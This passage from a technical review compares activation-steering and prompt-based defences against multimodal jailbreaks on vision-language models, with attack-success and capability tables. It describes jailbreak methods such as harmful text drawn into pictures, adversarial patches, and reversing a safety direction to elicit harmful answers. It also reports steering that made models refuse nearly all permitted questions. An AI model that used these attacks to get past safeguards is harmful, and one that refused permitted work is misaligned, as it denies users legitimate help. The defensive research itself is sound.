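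*When Safety Overrides Vision* supports correcting later layers. Qwen3-VL 8B, LLaVA-1.6 7B and Phi-3-Vision answered harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain whenever the evidence was unclear. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL declined to answer 32% of the questions from VQA-v2. The researchers computed a direction at each layer as the mean activation of abstentions minus the mean activation of answers. Subtracting this direction while the model answered reduced abstentions much more at a late layer than at an early one.

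This result is compatible with the others because it measures something different. Subtracting the difference in means moves the average abstention exactly onto the average answer at that layer. Near the output, the two groups differ largely in the word the model is about to produce, so the subtraction comes close to replacing one first word with another. The instruction also gave the model the exact sentence to use when abstaining, so this abstention is a poor model of trained refusal.

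ShiftDC restores a signal of harm that later layers must turn into a refusal. This could be why Zou and colleagues found that correcting only the last ten layers worked much worse than starting in the middle. With CMRM, Liu and colleagues got most of the gain by correcting layers 5 to 24, but they never tried a range without the middle layers. Correcting only early layers is usually a poor choice, and the middle layers are a reasonable place to start. Whether to include the late layers depends on the method.

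### Removing a whole set of directions

CARE differs from the other methods in looking for directions along which attack inputs vary more than harmless ones. CMRM, ShiftDC and MARS all work with differences between averages. CARE first scores the image and text tokens and keeps the most relevant eighth of them. It then computes the covariance matrix of their activations, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, for attacks (C_m) and for harmless inputs (C_b). The directions u are solutions of

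C_m u = λ C_b u

where λ is the ratio of the two variances along u. If attacks have a variance of 9 along a direction and harmless inputs have a variance of 1, then λ = 9. For images and text separately, the directions with the highest ratios become the columns of a matrix U. It changes the output h of the feed-forward step to

P = I − UUᵀ

h′ = Ph + β(I − P) h_benign

The first term removes the harmful directions. The second replaces some of what was removed with the values of a typical harmless activation, and β sets the strength. CARE does this once with the image directions and once with the text directions, then mixes the two results, giving more weight to the larger change.

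The formula's UUᵀ term removes exactly the component along u only if u has length 1. The solutions u are instead scaled so that harmless inputs have a variance of 1 along them, which generally gives them a different length. If harmless activations have a variance of 4 along a direction, u has length ½ and the formula removes only a quarter of the component. If the variance is ¼, u has length 2 and the formula removes four times the component, which reverses its sign. As written, the method can therefore remove more or less than a projection would, though the published code may rescale the directions.

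CARE reduced attack success on JailBreakV from 45.7% to 7.0% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 20.0% to 6.6% in Qwen2.5-VL. The best competing methods were SPO-VLM, another steering method, at 10.4% in LLaVA-OneVision, and JailGuard, which looks for unstable responses to altered versions of an input, at 9.5% in Qwen2.5-VL. The paper gives two different rates for the undefended LLaVA-OneVision on this benchmark, 45.7% in the main comparison and 22.0% in the ablation. The reduction is large with either figure, but the main comparison probably exaggerates it if 22.0% is correct.

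With CARE, scores on MM-Vet, which tests general ability, fell by 5.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2% for LLaVA-OneVision. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 of the benchmark's items.

### Five defences on LLaVA-1.5

Wei and colleagues, who developed JRS-Rem, made the broadest comparison of the methods in this section. They included two defences that don't change activations. AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and ECSO, as used in this comparison, replaces every image with a caption.

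Each picture combines a generated image with drawn words. The typed request is harmful in the first three columns and neutral in the last two, where the harm is in the picture.

| Attack success on LLaVA-1.5 7B (%) | HADES, typed | MM-SafetyBench, typed | RedTeam2K, typed | HADES, in picture | MM-SafetyBench, in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
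| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 30.1 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 60.4 | 38.3 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 44.1 | 26.8 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 35.2 | 45.8 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 19.1 |

JRS-Rem clearly leads on three of the five tests. On the other two, RedTeam2K and HADES with the harm in the picture, it does no better than AdaShield, a paragraph of instructions. CMRM and ShiftDC, which change activations much as JRS-Rem does, do worse in every column than replacing the picture with a caption.

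The researchers computed JRS-Rem's direction from 100 HADES examples. They excluded those examples from testing, but the method could still have had an advantage on HADES. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because computing the direction from MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam2K instead changed attack success by at most 1.7 points on the three benchmarks with typed harm.

### Why ShiftDC looks weaker here

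In Zou and colleagues' tests, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%. In Wei and colleagues' comparison above, it reduced the rate on HADES only from 84.9% to 72.9%. The two studies got similar results where their tests are most alike, on MM-SafetyBench with the harm in the picture. Wei and colleagues measured a drop from 67.2% to 38.3%, and Zou and colleagues, using drawn words, measured one from 69.3% to 39.7%. The disagreement is therefore mainly about HADES, and a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain all of it, because ShiftDC worked much better on HADES with ShareGPT4V 7B, reducing the rate from 71.7% to 26.5%.

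Several differences between the studies could contribute:

- The judges differ. Zou and colleagues' list of refusal phrases, which includes "However" and "avoid", could count a harmful answer with a warning as a refusal and make a defence look stronger. Wei and colleagues took a majority vote of a shorter list and two judge models.
- The safety direction came from MM-SafetyBench requests in Wei and colleagues' version, so it may suit HADES less well.
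- Wei and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 7B write the captions for every model, while Zou and colleagues had each model write its own.
- Wei and colleagues' description of the two competing activation methods doesn't say which layers they corrected, and the starting layer made a large difference in ShiftDC's original tests.

ShiftDC may also have a real weakness when the harmful content is typed. ECSO used the same captions as ShiftDC, yet it reduced attack success on HADES to 31.6%. ShiftDC restores only one coordinate of the caption's activation, the one that separates harmful from harmless text. If the image weakens refusal mostly along other directions, as Wei and colleagues argue, ShiftDC would leave most of that weakening uncorrected. Correcting the wrong layers would have the same result.

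The gap for CMRM is even larger. Liu and colleagues used it to reduce attack success on VLSafe to 3.15%, close to the rate for text. In Wei and colleagues' tests, attack success with CMRM was still 74.5% on HADES and rose slightly on RedTeam2K. Their version also seems to have broken the model, judging by the measurements of general ability.

### Loss of general ability

The table gives LLaVA-1.5's scores on three tests that contain no harmful requests. MM-Vet is scored out of 100, ScienceQA as a percentage, and MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, out of 2,800.

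| LLaVA-1.5 7B | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| ECSO | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1505.9 |
| AdaShield | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1292.3 |
| JRS-Rem | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

With CMRM, LLaVA-1.5 scored 679.8 on MME, ShareGPT4V scored 701.5 and InternVL-Chat 19B scored 639.7, about as well as a model that always gives the same answer. MME has 14 parts and asks two questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for each part is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of pictures for which both answers are correct. A model that always says "yes" therefore gets 50 + 0 points per part, or 700 in total, and random guessing gets about 50 + 25, or 1,050 in total.

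CMRM lost 19 points on ScienceQA in Wei and colleagues' comparison, but only about two in Liu and colleagues' tests. Wei and colleagues used the version that computes a separate correction for each request, but they don't report its strength. Liu and colleagues showed that too strong a correction makes answers worse, and subtracting the same shift again at every layer would have a similar effect. Either way, the comparison is a poor test of CMRM as its developers intended it.

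ECSO's reported MM-Vet scores also need caution. All three models scored exactly 30.1 with it, although their scores without a defence ranged from 32.1 to 39.5. The shared captions might make the scores similar, but identical values suggest a copying error.

JRS-Rem's MME score didn't change, since ordinary questions rarely exceed its threshold. Removing the threshold lowered accuracy on ScienceQA from 64.0% to 59.3%, while attack success on HADES improved by just one point. Newer models were slightly more sensitive. With the usual threshold, Qwen3-VL 8B lost 1.5 points on ScienceQA and 14.9 on MME.

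### Refusing too much, or too little

General tests rarely include harmless requests that sound harmful, so a correction can pass all three and still cause over-refusal. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, show how easily this can happen. They trained a small network to change LLaVA-1.5's activations so that the model would refuse questions outside permitted subjects, for example any question that wasn't about biology. The training used 200 permitted and 200 forbidden questions.

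One training term penalises the network when its average change to permitted questions points the same way as its average change to forbidden ones. With this term, the model refused 93% to 99.5% of forbidden questions and at most 9.5% of permitted ones. Without it, the model still refused at least 93% of forbidden questions, but also 80.5% to 100% of permitted ones, because the network had learned to push everything towards refusal. The two versions would have looked equally good in a test with only forbidden questions. The questions covered harmless school topics, so the figures don't measure safety, but the same failure is possible in any method that pushes activations towards refusal.

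Corrections that reduce refusal can instead lead the model to give more wrong answers. In the abstention study, suppressing the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL raised correct answers on VQA-v2 from 63% to 81%, while wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, abstentions fell from 56% to 1%. Correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but wrong answers rose from 3% to 33%. The model had evidently been abstaining on many POPE questions that it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

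### Computation, access and attacks

MARS needs no extra runs of the model. ShiftDC needs a caption for every picture. The original ECSO has the model rate the safety of every first answer it gives, and needs a caption only when that rating is unsafe. JRS-Rem needs two extra passes over the input. Wei and colleagues consider these passes negligible because generating the answer, which is typically longer than 128 words or word parts, takes most of the computing time. In an application that asks for a single "yes" or "no", the passes would take up a much larger share of that time.

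All the activation methods need access to the model's internals, so a company can apply them to its own model, but a customer who only sends requests can't. AdaShield and ECSO only need control over the input. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also switch the correction off.

JRS-Rem doesn't help against attacks that use only text. Without an image, the activation is the same as its text-only reference, so there is no shift to remove. CMRM and ShiftDC have the same limitation because they also correct a shift that an image causes. An attacker who knows the direction could also use it. When Wei and colleagues added the direction to requests that LLaVA-1.5 had refused, the model gave harmful answers to up to 80% of them.

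An attacker who knows about the correction might design a picture to avoid it. Wei and colleagues tested this by optimising a patch that covered the top quarter of each picture, with full access to the corrected model and a penalty for exceeding the threshold. The attack succeeded on at most 14% of 100 HADES examples, compared with 12% for a patch optimised without knowledge of the defence. But the patch didn't make the pictures more effective even against the undefended model, where patched pictures succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 84.9% for ordinary HADES pictures. The test therefore doesn't show how well JRS-Rem would work against a stronger attack.

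### Newer models

When the harmful content is typed, newer models give fewer harmful answers without correction, so a correction has less to fix. With JRS-Rem, attack success on HADES fell from 14.9% to 2.8% in Qwen2-VL 7B, from 11.1% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 2.4% to 0.9% in Qwen3-VL 8B. In Qwen3-VL, the method prevents fewer than two harmful answers per hundred requests.

A correction can help more when the harm is in the picture. D'Incà and colleagues gave five recent models the HADES pictures with either the original harmful request or a neutral one. The neutral request reduced Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 94.7% to 62.0% and Molmo2's from 89.4% to 17.2%. MARS raised both rates above 90%. On MM-SafetyBench, where the typed request is also neutral, the effect of MARS varied more. It raised the refusal rate from 46.3% to 85.3% in Qwen3-VL but only from 23.7% to 32.5% in Gemma 3.

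MARS was not the best choice for every model. On Qwen3.5, AdaSteer, the steering method made for text-only models, scored 80.0% on MM-SafetyBench against 76.9% for MARS. It also kept MMMU accuracy at 52.0%, while MARS reduced it to 38.2%. However, AdaSteer raised Qwen3.5's refusals by only one point on the captioning test with unsafe pictures.

ECSO was much less effective on these models than on LLaVA-1.5. On HADES, it changed refusal rates by at most 5.2 points in four of the five models, but raised Molmo2's from 17.2% to 73.2%. D'Incà and colleagues used the original method, which checks the first answer, while Wei and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues, captioned every picture. ECSO's rank among the defences therefore depends partly on which version a study uses.

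The trained probe from Wang, Ma and colleagues also did worse in another team's tests. In the original study, it nearly eliminated harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench. When D'Incà and colleagues tested it on newer models, it still made them refuse at least 98% of that benchmark's requests, but Gemma 3 also refused to caption 71.1% of safe pictures. Accuracy on MMMU fell from 51.3% to 41.3% in InternVL3.5 and from 50.8% to 30.8% in Qwen3.5.
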